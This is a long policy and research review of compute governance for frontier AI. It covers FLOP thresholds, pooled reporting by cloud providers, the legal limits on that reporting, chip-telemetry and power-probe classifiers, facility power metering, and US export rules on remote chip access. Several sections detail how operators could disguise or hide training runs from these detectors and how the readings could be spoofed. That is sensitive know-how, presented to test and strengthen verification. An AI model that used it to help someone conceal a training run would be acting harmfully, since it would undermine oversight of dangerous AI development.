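Even when the method works perfectly, it can miss a dangerous model if the threshold is in the wrong place. *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance*, a 2025 report by Moon, Vedula and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, concludes that FLOP thresholds alone miss many capable models. Its model uses game theory, the study of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does.

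This conclusion differs from Seferis and Fist's because the two works define failure differently. Seferis and Fist assume that the models worth catching are those above the threshold, and ask whether a developer can build one undetected. A developer whose model needs less compute doesn't have to evade their method. They acknowledge that better algorithms are a problem for fixed thresholds and want experts to revisit the thresholds regularly.

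Heim and colleagues make an argument that depends on the same assumption. They expect each new generation of models to need around ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold is set just above the compute used for current models, a developer training a next-generation model would have to split the run among more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and few providers have that much capacity. This argument is reasonable for developers who want to overtake the frontier, but it doesn't apply to those who would be satisfied with the capabilities of an existing model.

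There are probably more developers of the second kind every year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND report, presents an economic model in which more actors find a capability worth acquiring as the cost of reproducing it falls.

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would mean lowering the rate limit by the same factor, from about 2,700 H100s to 270. Many more customers would exceed it, and Seferis and Fist's case for tolerating false alarms depends on there being few. A regulator could also use other signals alongside FLOP. One, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes from RAND's game-theoretic analysis, is the share of a chip's instructions that are multiply-accumulate operations (the paired multiplications and additions that make up most AI work). This could help separate AI from other computing, though inference consists largely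 of the same operations as training. Scher and Thiergart suggest watching whether the values in a chip's memory keep changing, because training rewrites the weights and inference doesn't. They estimate that this could take up to three years to develop.

### Pooling records between providers

A provider can apply the rate limit to a run it hosts alone, even one that lasts only a week, but not to a run spread over several providers at once. In that case it sees only its own share of the chips, which may look unremarkable.

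Seferis and Fist propose letting providers send their reports to a central body with a code in place of each customer's name. The code protects privacy, but it works only if every provider uses the same code for a given customer. Someone must therefore keep a list matching codes to verified identities, and that list would be sensitive.

Privacy law is a smaller obstacle than it may seem because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects individuals and puts fewer limits on data about companies, which are the only customers likely to train frontier models. But customer records also contain employees' names and contact details, and a provider needs a legal basis to use those for a new purpose. Sending personal data abroad is harder, since the European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements that allowed companies to transfer it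 from the EU to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead report to the government of the customer's own country, if that country is an ally, and the two governments could then exchange some of the information.

In the United States, how much the government can make providers disclose is a constitutional question. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, distinguishes between objective measurements and the contents of a customer's work. She thinks the government can probably require reports of measurements such as processing power used and length of training. Customers already share this information with the provider, which weakens their claim to privacy under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. They have a stronger claim to privacy for data they have encrypted. She thinks a law that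 made providers build tools to decrypt it would probably also violate the First Amendment, because it would compel them to write code, which she regards as speech.

The methods in this section fit Lu's distinction because they need chip-hours, rates and traffic volumes. The distinction is a problem for rules that require providers to judge what a model can do. Under a draft US rule from 2024, providers would have had to report foreign customers' training runs based partly on the model's capabilities, but the draft did not specify how providers would determine those capabilities.

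Cloud providers could breach competition law if they exchanged these reports directly. Records of training runs show how much a developer is spending and when its next model may be ready. Some of the largest providers, such as Google, also develop models and would learn their rivals' plans. Heim and colleagues mention the antitrust risk and call for a secure way to exchange the information, but they don't analyse the law. A central body that collected the reports and told providers only which customers to investigate would reduce the risk, though someone would have to create it and give it authority.

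The legal basis for this is weak. Seferis and Fist write that providers are already required to verify their customers' identities. But CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, wrote in June 2026 that cloud providers in the United States had no binding obligation to verify customers or to share the information with the government. It thinks providers probably know something about their largest customers. But a provider that knows its own customers only informally has no way to learn that one of them is also renting chips from a competitor.

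## Experiments on recognising training from chip telemetry

Billing records can show that a customer kept thousands of chips busy, but not whether the customer was training a model or running one. The chips' own readings may show which. Researchers already had classifiers that could recognise undisguised training from these readings, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Two groups published such tests within the next five months.

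### What a GPU reports about itself

Every recent Nvidia GPU has counters that monitoring software can read without slowing the chip down. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second:

- how busy the processor is
- how busy the memory is
- how much memory is in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and of the memory (two counters)
- the flow of data to and from the rest of the computer (two counters)

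None of these reveals a model's weights, its training data or its code. Profiling tools that count individual operations give more detail, but Rahman and Tajdari cite one that adds 1,200–5,300% to a program's running time.

In these readings, a training GPU's memory fills up at the start and then stays level, and its power and utilisation follow a regular pattern. The load on a GPU that serves users is less regular.

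Because of the backward pass, training on a given number of tokens uses about three times as much energy as inference on them. Rahman and Tajdari also give this as a physical reason why training should be hard to hide. But the counters don't show how many tokens the chip has processed, and inference on three times as many tokens may use just as much energy. In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari compared how much calculation different programs do for each byte they move to or from memory. Of 286 set-ups that weren't training, 35% fell within the range typical of training. The classifier therefore has to rely on how the readings change over time.

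One reading a second is too slow to follow a cycle shorter than two seconds, and many training steps are that short. The classifier probably recognises most training by slower patterns, such as how memory fills and how steady the load is.

### Five rounds of evasion

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models from four generations, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised in some way. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

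Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees (here 400) that each sort a recording through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the power draw varied by more than a certain amount. The classifier then combines the trees' results by vote. Its inputs are 166 statistics, which they calculate from windows of up to a minute (30 seconds for the main results). Most are simple, such as averages and ranges. Others measure whether a signal repeats, or how long memory use takes to level off.

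The version proposed for real use has two stages. One forest detects whether the work is AI, and a second detects whether it is training. The second forest doesn't use absolute levels of power and memory, so an evader can't disguise training merely by running the chip at levels typical of inference.

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises, tested them on the current classifier, and then retrained it with examples of those disguises. They ended up with 20 families of evasion.

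| Round | Evader's approach | Detected by the existing classifier | Detected after retraining without that family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Change how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Use less memory or imitate other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mix training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combine earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spread the training across chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
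| 5 | Study the classifier and exploit its weaknesses | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The last column shows the results of held-out tests, in which Rahman and Tajdari removed every example of one family, retrained the classifier on everything else, and measured how often it recognised the missing family. This simulates an evader using a new method. Once the classifier had seen examples of a family, it caught that family every time.

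The average held-out detection rate was 95.2% for the 18 families in the first four rounds and 92.2% for all 20. Five families had rates below 90%. The family with the lowest rate, 42.6%, fine-tunes a small part of a model amid a lot of inference, and its designers knew the classifier's inner workings.

The 43–87% range covers only the two families from the fifth round, in which the evader had that knowledge. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. But the classifier caught one family from the first round, which required no inside knowledge, only 59% of the time.

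They conclude that defenders have the advantage. That seems right for familiar disguises, but less so for new ones. In every round, at least some of the new disguises got past the existing classifier part of the time. The defender then received labelled examples of them straight away, because the same two people acted as both attacker and defender. A real inspector would get examples only after catching someone by other means or inventing the same disguise independently.

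### What 98.2% accuracy means

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a classifier labels correctly. The detection rate is the share of training cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. In Rahman and Tajdari's main test, accuracy was 98.2%, the detection rate 98.9% and the false-alarm rate 3.1%. The classifier had not seen the runs in this test, but it could have seen other runs of the same programs and disguises, so the 98.2% mostly measures how well it recognises familiar work.

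Accuracy also depends on the mix of workloads. About 62% of the runs in the study were training, far more than most cloud providers would find among their customers. If a provider checked 10,000 workloads, of which 100 were training, the classifier would flag 99 of the 100 at the rates above, along with about 303 of the 9,900 others. About three in four alarms would be false, yet accuracy would still be 97%, and a classifier that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. If every workload were training with the hardest disguise, accuracy would fall to about 43%.

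The false-alarm rate is for a single 30-second window, and there are 120 of those in an hour. If the errors were spread evenly, a GPU that isn't training would set off nearly four false alarms an hour. They are probably uneven, because a few kinds of work that resemble training may cause most of them. In that case, the classifier would rarely flag most customers but would flag a few constantly. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the probability of training it requires before it acts, but it will then miss more of the disguised runs. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer a lower threshold.

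The classifier worked well on unfamiliar GPU models. When trained without any data from one of the nine GPU models, it was still at least 99.4% accurate on that model, and it reached 100% on eight of the nine. Its training data probably included the same programs running on other GPUs, though, so this tested it on new chips rather than new workloads. A classifier trained on just one consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

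### A probe on the power cable

An inspector can also measure a GPU's electricity directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 other workloads. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

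At this speed the probe can pick up the parts of a single training step. When the chip updates the weights at the end of a step, the speed of its memory limits the work, so the processor briefly draws less power. Inference has no such update. A much slower probe would also work, because almost all of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the data to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still 95%.

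Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, each time training the classifier without the disguise it was tested on. For three of them, the classifier caught at least 99% of recordings. The fourth is similar to the hardest case in the telemetry study, and the classifier caught it only 48–88% of the time. An extra rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. But they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would do against a disguise nobody had anticipated. The rule also caused some more false alarms on recordings they had not used to calibrate it.

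The telemetry study's average over unseen disguises is 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly cite another figure from the study, 98.2%, as that average. Even with the correct figure, the two methods are hard to rank because the studies used different workloads and disguises.

### What hiding costs

Rahman and Tajdari used a plug-in meter to measure the electricity drawn by one desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than its GPU reported. Four of their methods for disguising training raised this gap to 180–230 watts by keeping the main processor busy. The GPU's counters can't show this, so a meter at the wall would add useful evidence. Rahman and Tajdari claim that hiding training is uneconomic at frontier scale, but they didn't measure how much the disguises slowed training, and an extra 100 watts or so on a desktop doesn't establish the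 claim.

Gargiulo and Kulp have better evidence on how much disguises slow training. Their four disguises reduced tokens trained per second by 28–69%. With the same losses, the earlier example of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s would take between 203 and 476 days instead of 146. An inspector would have much more time to detect the run, and the developer could make up the lost time only by using more chips.

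The disguise that is hardest to detect changes only a small part of the weights, so it is poorly suited to building a frontier model. It is much more useful to someone who already has one, perhaps stolen, and wants to change its behaviour. Telemetry may therefore be better at catching large training runs from scratch than at catching the smaller jobs that intruders and insiders could manage.

### Checking against declared work

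A classifier can fail on workloads unlike those it learned from. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used new recordings from the same type of GPU to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The first, which had learned only from undisguised work, missed every window of a run in which training shared the chip with inference. The second, which had also learned from disguised training, detected that run but labelled all of the honest prompt processing (the first stage of answering a user) as training. Kimpson's model was much smaller than theirs and his equipment took fewer readings, which may explain part of the failure, but an inspector in a real data centre would face similar differences.

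In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what the GPU will run, and the inspector records the current during each declared workload. A detector then flags anything that doesn't resemble those recordings, rather than trying to recognise training. It learned from no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time.

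The method depends on honest recordings of declared work. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of declared work that set the detector's threshold. The detector then missed the best-hidden training run entirely and gave no sign of a problem. He recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly run training of their own to check that the alarm works. The recordings should also span several days, because a detector set up with recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and the operator may have made a mistake or run a harmless scientific program.

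### Who controls the readings

Telemetry is most useful to a cloud provider checking on a tenant, because a tenant that controls only its own programs can't falsify the counters. But a tenant that rents a whole machine and installs its own operating system may also control the software that reads the counters.

An owner who hides training from a regulator always controls that software, and could report invented numbers or replay readings from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can fix this. The 98.2% accuracy, and the 43% in the hardest case, hold only if the readings are genuine.

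A current probe avoids this problem if it belongs to the inspector, but somebody has to install and guard it.

| Method | Access needed | What the verifier has to trust | Largest test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Software readings from each GPU | The hardware and software that report the readings | 8 GPUs |
| Current probe with a classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | The power cables of each GPU | The probe, and the classifier's grasp of unfamiliar work | 1 GPU |
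| Current probe with declared work (Kimpson) | The power cables, plus recordings of every permitted workload | The probe, and the honesty of the recordings | 1 GPU |

Gargiulo and Kulp think probes would probably require continuous on-site monitoring. At two bytes per reading, 20,000 probes running at 10 MHz would also generate 400 gigabytes of data a second, or about 1.5 gigabytes if each took 38,000 readings a second. An inspector could fit probes to only some GPUs, but the operator might then put the hidden training on the others.

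Rahman and Tajdari propose three remedies for telemetry from an owner's chips:

1. The monitor reads the counters through a protected part of the GPU that the owner's software can't alter.
2. The hardware signs each reading with a secret key. The signature also covers a fresh number from the verifier, so the owner can't substitute old readings.
3. The machine checks the monitoring software when it starts, so the owner can't replace it with a version that labels everything as inference.

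They didn't build any of these, and their conclusion leaves open whether anyone can. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that Nvidia designed the existing performance counters for debugging, not to resist tampering. It also reports that no one has a working prototype of a meter built into the chip to count operations, and such a meter would need similar protection against tampering. Some components are available, including open-source designs for secure processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Fitting them to AI chips would still take years, and the chips already in use would not have them.

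### From one machine to thousands

The largest machine in these experiments had eight GPUs, while a frontier run uses thousands spread over many machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips must exchange so much data. In their held-out tests, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the four multi-GPU disguises were similar to one another. When Rahman and Tajdari held one out, the classifier had still learned from others like it. They also say the classifier recognised traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, but none of the nine counters measures that traffic, so the classifier could only have detected it indirectly.

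Kimpson and colleagues' work on metering whole facilities gives a better reason for optimism. A GPU training alone does not pause to exchange results with others, so its power draw varies little over a training step. On the single A100 they measured, the variation was about 0.4% of the card's power. Chips in a cluster pause together, which should make the rhythm in their power draw much clearer.

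Larger systems may also make innocent work harder to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test inference for many simultaneous users, which they list as a notable gap. Large commercial chatbots run this kind of workload, and it is also the most natural cover story for a customer with thousands of GPUs. A provider could fill this gap from its own records of honest customers, and would need to do so before it cut anyone off because of an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari also didn't test chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs, or disguises that rewrite the low-level code on the GPU.

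## Simulations of detecting training from a facility's power draw

In a training cluster, each chip's power draw drops sharply when it stops calculating to exchange results. Thousands of chips do this at almost the same time, so the whole building's power draw falls and rises with every training step, often about once a second. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while it computes and 7 while it communicates.

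A meter on the building's supply cable can record this rhythm without going through the operator's chips or software, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's reports. Having to trust them is the main weakness of chip telemetry. But the verifier must be sure that nobody has tampered with the meter and that no other cable or generator supplies the chips. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop or identify.

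### Measurements from real clusters

Few power measurements from large training clusters are public. Some of the most useful are in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Their readings from a large training job on racks of H100s show a rhythm in the power draw, with most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). They published the readings because swings of tens of megawatts at these frequencies can shake generators and destabilise transmission lines.

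The rhythm of a training load may often be slower than once a second. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment with a trace based on the Microsoft readings, in which the deepest dips came about every 22 seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes steps of one to ten seconds. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that a training load can have two rhythms, with fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz inside a slower cycle.

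### A simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues had no power readings from a real facility, so they tested their detector on simulated ones. They used a model of training that Ko and Zhu built to study the stability of power grids in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). Each simulated run has its own rate, between 0.5 and 1.5 training steps per second. The chips calculate for 55–80% of each step, and then their power draw drops by about 30%. The length of each step varies randomly, typically by about 10%.

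Ko and Zhu chose these values from published studies of GPUs and data centres. The 30% drop is smaller than the 80% drop that Jensen and colleagues report for an H100, so the simulated signal may be weaker than a real one. At the model's 850 watts per chip, a 30% drop across a cluster of 20,000 chips is still about 5 megawatts.

Kimpson and colleagues added drift to the model because one slow component can slow a whole cluster by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Random differences between steps average out over a few minutes, but a lasting slowdown changes the rhythm's frequency.

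Kimpson and colleagues also had to build their own model of inference, because Ko and Zhu didn't include one. It combines a steady load with random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz, slower changes in the amount of work, and short bursts when new prompts arrive. They deliberately made the fluctuations large, so simulated inference varies more than training does in the frequency range that the detector searches, but no single frequency stands out. They haven't compared this model with readings from a real chatbot service. This is an important limitation because inference is the innocent case, and every false-alarm rate below depends on how it is modeled.

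In each simulated facility, one main workload accounts for 90% of the peak AI load, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main workload is either inference, as the operator has declared, or a hidden training run. The detector must determine which it is from five minutes of power readings.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The obvious test is to break the power readings down by frequency and look for a sharp peak. When the rhythm was steady, this detected 98% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Drift spreads the peak across neighbouring frequencies, so the test detected only 59% of runs when the rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 Hz, and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 Hz.

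Kimpson and colleagues replaced it with Viterbi tracking, a method that researchers already use to follow moving signals in sonar and gravitational-wave data. It works as follows:

1. Cut the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz relative to the frame's median.
3. Find the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains points for strong frequencies and loses points for jumping between them.
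4. Raise an alarm if the best path's average score exceeds a threshold.

The score is

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k_j*, *j*) − *λ* × Σ |*k_j* − *k_(j−1)*| ]

*N* is the number of frames and *k_j* is the frequency chosen in frame *j*. *L* is the logarithm of that frequency's relative strength, and *λ*, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for moving to the next frequency up or down. The algorithm finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying them all, because the best path to any frequency must extend a best path to a frequency in the previous frame.

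A training run produces a strong line that moves slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around at random, and the penalty for following it would cancel out the gains. One inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

When the operator made no attempt to hide, the tracker detected every run with drift of up to 0.4 Hz and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested, 1.5 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues also built an idealised test that used the exact average spectra of both kinds of simulated facility. It detected every run, so a better detector could improve on the tracker by at most four percentage points.

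The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32%, because the average then covers about one whole training step and cancels the rise and fall in power. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. A purpose-built meter can easily meet these requirements, but a power company's ordinary records are too coarse. Choukse and colleagues write that utilities compare planned and actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes.

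### Detection when the operator hides the run

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows the detector and its threshold. They tried eight hiding strategies at 46 settings in total. The tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings, whereas the simpler tests missed up to 88% at some settings. Strategies that leave the chips idle slowed training considerably and hid little of it. The most successful hid 24% of windows and made training take 159% longer per token.

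Making the training schedule irregular was the only strategy that hid most windows. Kimpson and colleagues tested two versions of it.

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-minute windows missed | 55% | 73% |
| Extra compute to train an equally good model | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

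The 93–267% range that Kimpson and colleagues quote for the overhead of hiding training is a little misleading, because a sensible operator would never choose version A. Version B has a lower overhead and is harder to detect. Tuning the training settings reduced its overhead further, to 81%.

Both versions need more compute because the model learns less from each token, not because the chips run more slowly. With 81–93% more compute, the earlier example of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 H100s would take 264 to 282 days instead of 146. But Kimpson and colleagues measured the overhead on a 30-million-parameter language model, more than 10,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. A standard formula for learning efficiency had predicted an overhead of 163% for version A, well below the 267% they measured, so it would be a poor basis for estimating the overhead at frontier scale.

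The verifier combines a day's 288 windows to get a result for the whole day. It compares each window with 5,000 innocent ones and converts the result into a number, which is above one if the window looks suspicious and below one if it doesn't. It multiplies these numbers together as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. This can still catch a run that looks innocent in most windows, if slightly more windows than expected look suspicious.

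Of the 200 simulated runs that used version B, 26 went undetected for the whole day. For 25 of those, the product didn't grow on average, so monitoring for more days wouldn't help. The 87% detection rate is an average over runs with randomly chosen rhythms, and the disguise works much better at some rhythms than others. Kimpson and colleagues tested each strategy separately, so an operator who combined them might be harder to detect than the simulation suggests.

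### How many false alarms to expect

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a verifier who acted on each five-minute window separately would get about 2.9 false alarms a day at every innocent site, because a day contains 288 windows. Across 500 such sites, that would be 1,440 false alarms a day.

Combining a day's windows lowers the intended false-alarm rate to 0.1% per site per day. Across 500 sites, that is one false alarm every two days, or about 180 a year. The simulations produced three false alarms in 2,000 innocent days, a rate of 0.15%. With so few alarms, the true rate is uncertain, and the 95% interval is from about one alarm every four days to two a day across the 500 sites.

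The 0.1% limit on false alarms holds however long the verifier watches, but the test becomes slower to detect training the longer it runs without any. By Kimpson and colleagues' formula, a typical innocent window multiplies the running product by about 0.82. An obvious training run would set off a fresh test within ten minutes, but a test that had already run for one innocent day would take about an hour and a half, and one that had run for a hundred innocent days would take more than five days. The verifier therefore has to restart the test in practice, and each restart adds another 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

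If one of the 500 sites began a hidden run each year, the verifier would have to investigate an alarm about every other day to find the one real alarm among about 180 false ones.

These figures also depend on innocent sites behaving like the simulated ones. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that have a regular cycle but aren't training, including a scientific program that repeats a calculation and a chatbot that receives requests at regular intervals. Three classifiers that used more information than the tracker's score still labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. A site with such a load would set off the alarm almost every day. If 1% of the 500 sites had one, they would cause about five false alarms a day, ten times as many as would occur by chance.

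Some of these cycles come from the equipment. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a 0.31–0.45 Hz ripple from the card's power management. It should matter less in a large cluster, where the cards' controllers aren't synchronized, so their ripples partly cancel.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that something at the site has a regular cycle. The verifier needs evidence other than power readings to prove that the cause is training, because a program that did all the calculations of training and then threw away the result would draw the same power.

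The easiest check is to compare the rhythm with those of known machines at the site. Gravitational-wave observatories keep lists of the frequencies their own instruments produce, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier do the same for each data centre. Drawing up the list requires a site survey. The verifier also can't treat a match as proof of innocence, because an operator who had seen the list could exploit it.

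If nothing on the list explains the alarm, the verifier can ask the operator what was running and check the answer. Baker and colleagues describe rerunning part of the declared work on computers the verifier controls and comparing the results. The verifier could also put probes on individual chips or interview staff. A refusal to cooperate would count against the operator, as in a financial audit. Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, which seems wise since most alarms will be false.

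Some agreements would permit small training runs, so the verifier would also have to estimate how large the suspicious one was. The same meter is much worse at this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the total energy *E* that a meter records as

*E* = *r_d* × *C_d* + *r_h* × *C_h* + *E_0*

*C_d* and *C_h* are the amounts of declared and hidden computation, *r_d* and *r_h* are the energy each uses per operation, and *E_0* covers everything else, such as idle power and cooling. The verifier knows only *E* and *C_d*. On an A100, the energy per operation in the 16-bit format varied by a factor of two depending on the numbers the chip was multiplying. The same energy reading could therefore come from declared computation with a high *r_d*, or from the same amount of declared computation with a lower *r_d* plus hidden computation.

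In the worst case, a verifier with only a power meter couldn't rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. This is an upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid 41%. With the strictest set of extra checks, including repeating the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%. If that figure also held for H100s, a cluster of 20,000 could hide about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 146 days, which is above the EU's threshold.

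### Batteries and power smoothing

Data centres are installing equipment to remove the regular power swings that help a verifier detect training, because those swings cause problems for others. Nvidia has built power smoothing into its GB200 hardware, which limits how quickly power can change and keeps it from falling below a set level. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a battery and an electrical filter in the rack. It spread a sudden 80% drop in power over 30 seconds or more, and equipment further up the supply line received only the smoothed load.

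An honest operator might therefore smooth away the signal just to satisfy the power company, which gives anyone hiding a training run a good excuse to do the same. Smoothing may also be much cheaper than an irregular training schedule. Choukse and colleagues developed software that fills the dips in power draw with extra calculations. It wastes electricity but slowed the main job by less than 5%. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated something similar, the tracker still detected every run. They didn't simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that one would hide the rhythm from a meter on the grid side.

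The proposed remedy is to put a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. This is easy if one large battery serves the whole building, but if each rack has its own battery, the verifier needs a meter in every rack. At 100 kilowatts per rack, the 22-megawatt example cluster would need about 220 meters. That is far fewer than 20,000 chip-level probes, but the inspector would have to work among the operator's machines, which isn't necessary with a meter on the supply cable.

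### Training that the tracker isn't designed to find

The tracker searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. The 22-second cycle in Jensen and colleagues' trace is far below that range, at about 0.05 Hz, though the same readings contain faster variation that the tracker might detect. A verifier could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames. Kimpson and colleagues argue that deliberately slowing the rhythm would eventually make learning less efficient, but this wouldn't affect a run whose steps are naturally slow.

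The method also depends on the chips working in step. In a separate test on asynchronous training, in which chips don't wait for one another, two of the three classifiers detected 47% and 59% of the recordings, while the third detected all of them. Training spread over several sites can still be synchronized if the sites wait for one another. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which proposes looking for training in grid operators' measurements, notes that the sites would then all show the same rhythm. A verifier with a meter at each site could look for matching patterns.

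Kimpson and colleagues plan to repeat their work with an external meter on a real multi-GPU cluster, but they don't yet have the equipment.

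## Rules that make cloud providers check their customers

A cloud provider can record every chip-hour it sells without knowing who used the chips. Banks have a similar problem with depositors, so governments require them to establish each customer's identity and ownership through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes extending these checks to companies that rent out AI chips. The US government would set a compute threshold high enough to exclude ordinary customers and adjust it over time. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those that are high-risk.

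The US government first tried to make American cloud companies check their customers, but did not finish the rules. In November 2026 it introduced a narrower version through its export controls, aimed at companies from China and other restricted countries.

### From the 2023 order to the export rules

Besides its reporting duty for large training runs, Executive Order 14110 required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak 16-bit speed. The order also directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

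In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required American providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, recording details such as name, address, means of payment and IP address, and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. American customers would have been exempt. The proposal rested partly on an older order about cyberattacks, so it didn't automatically lapse when the government rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025. But according to CNAS, no such requirement was in force by June 2026.

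Export controls, which developed separately, restrict who can buy advanced chips, but for years they didn't restrict who could rent them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers.

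BIS tried several remedies before it restricted renting directly. In 2023 it required a licence for chips exported to any country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, without saying whether this covered Chinese companies that only rented the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, but BIS announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made some chip sales to China conditional on customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that the overseas branches of Chinese companies also needed licences, but said that genuine data centre operators didn't have to stop using their chips as a result.

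### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS published the rule on 19 November, and it took effect that day. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

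The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the US government's measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore restricted.

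The rule counts data centres as one if their physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by placing 400 H100s for the same Chinese customer in each of two connected buildings.

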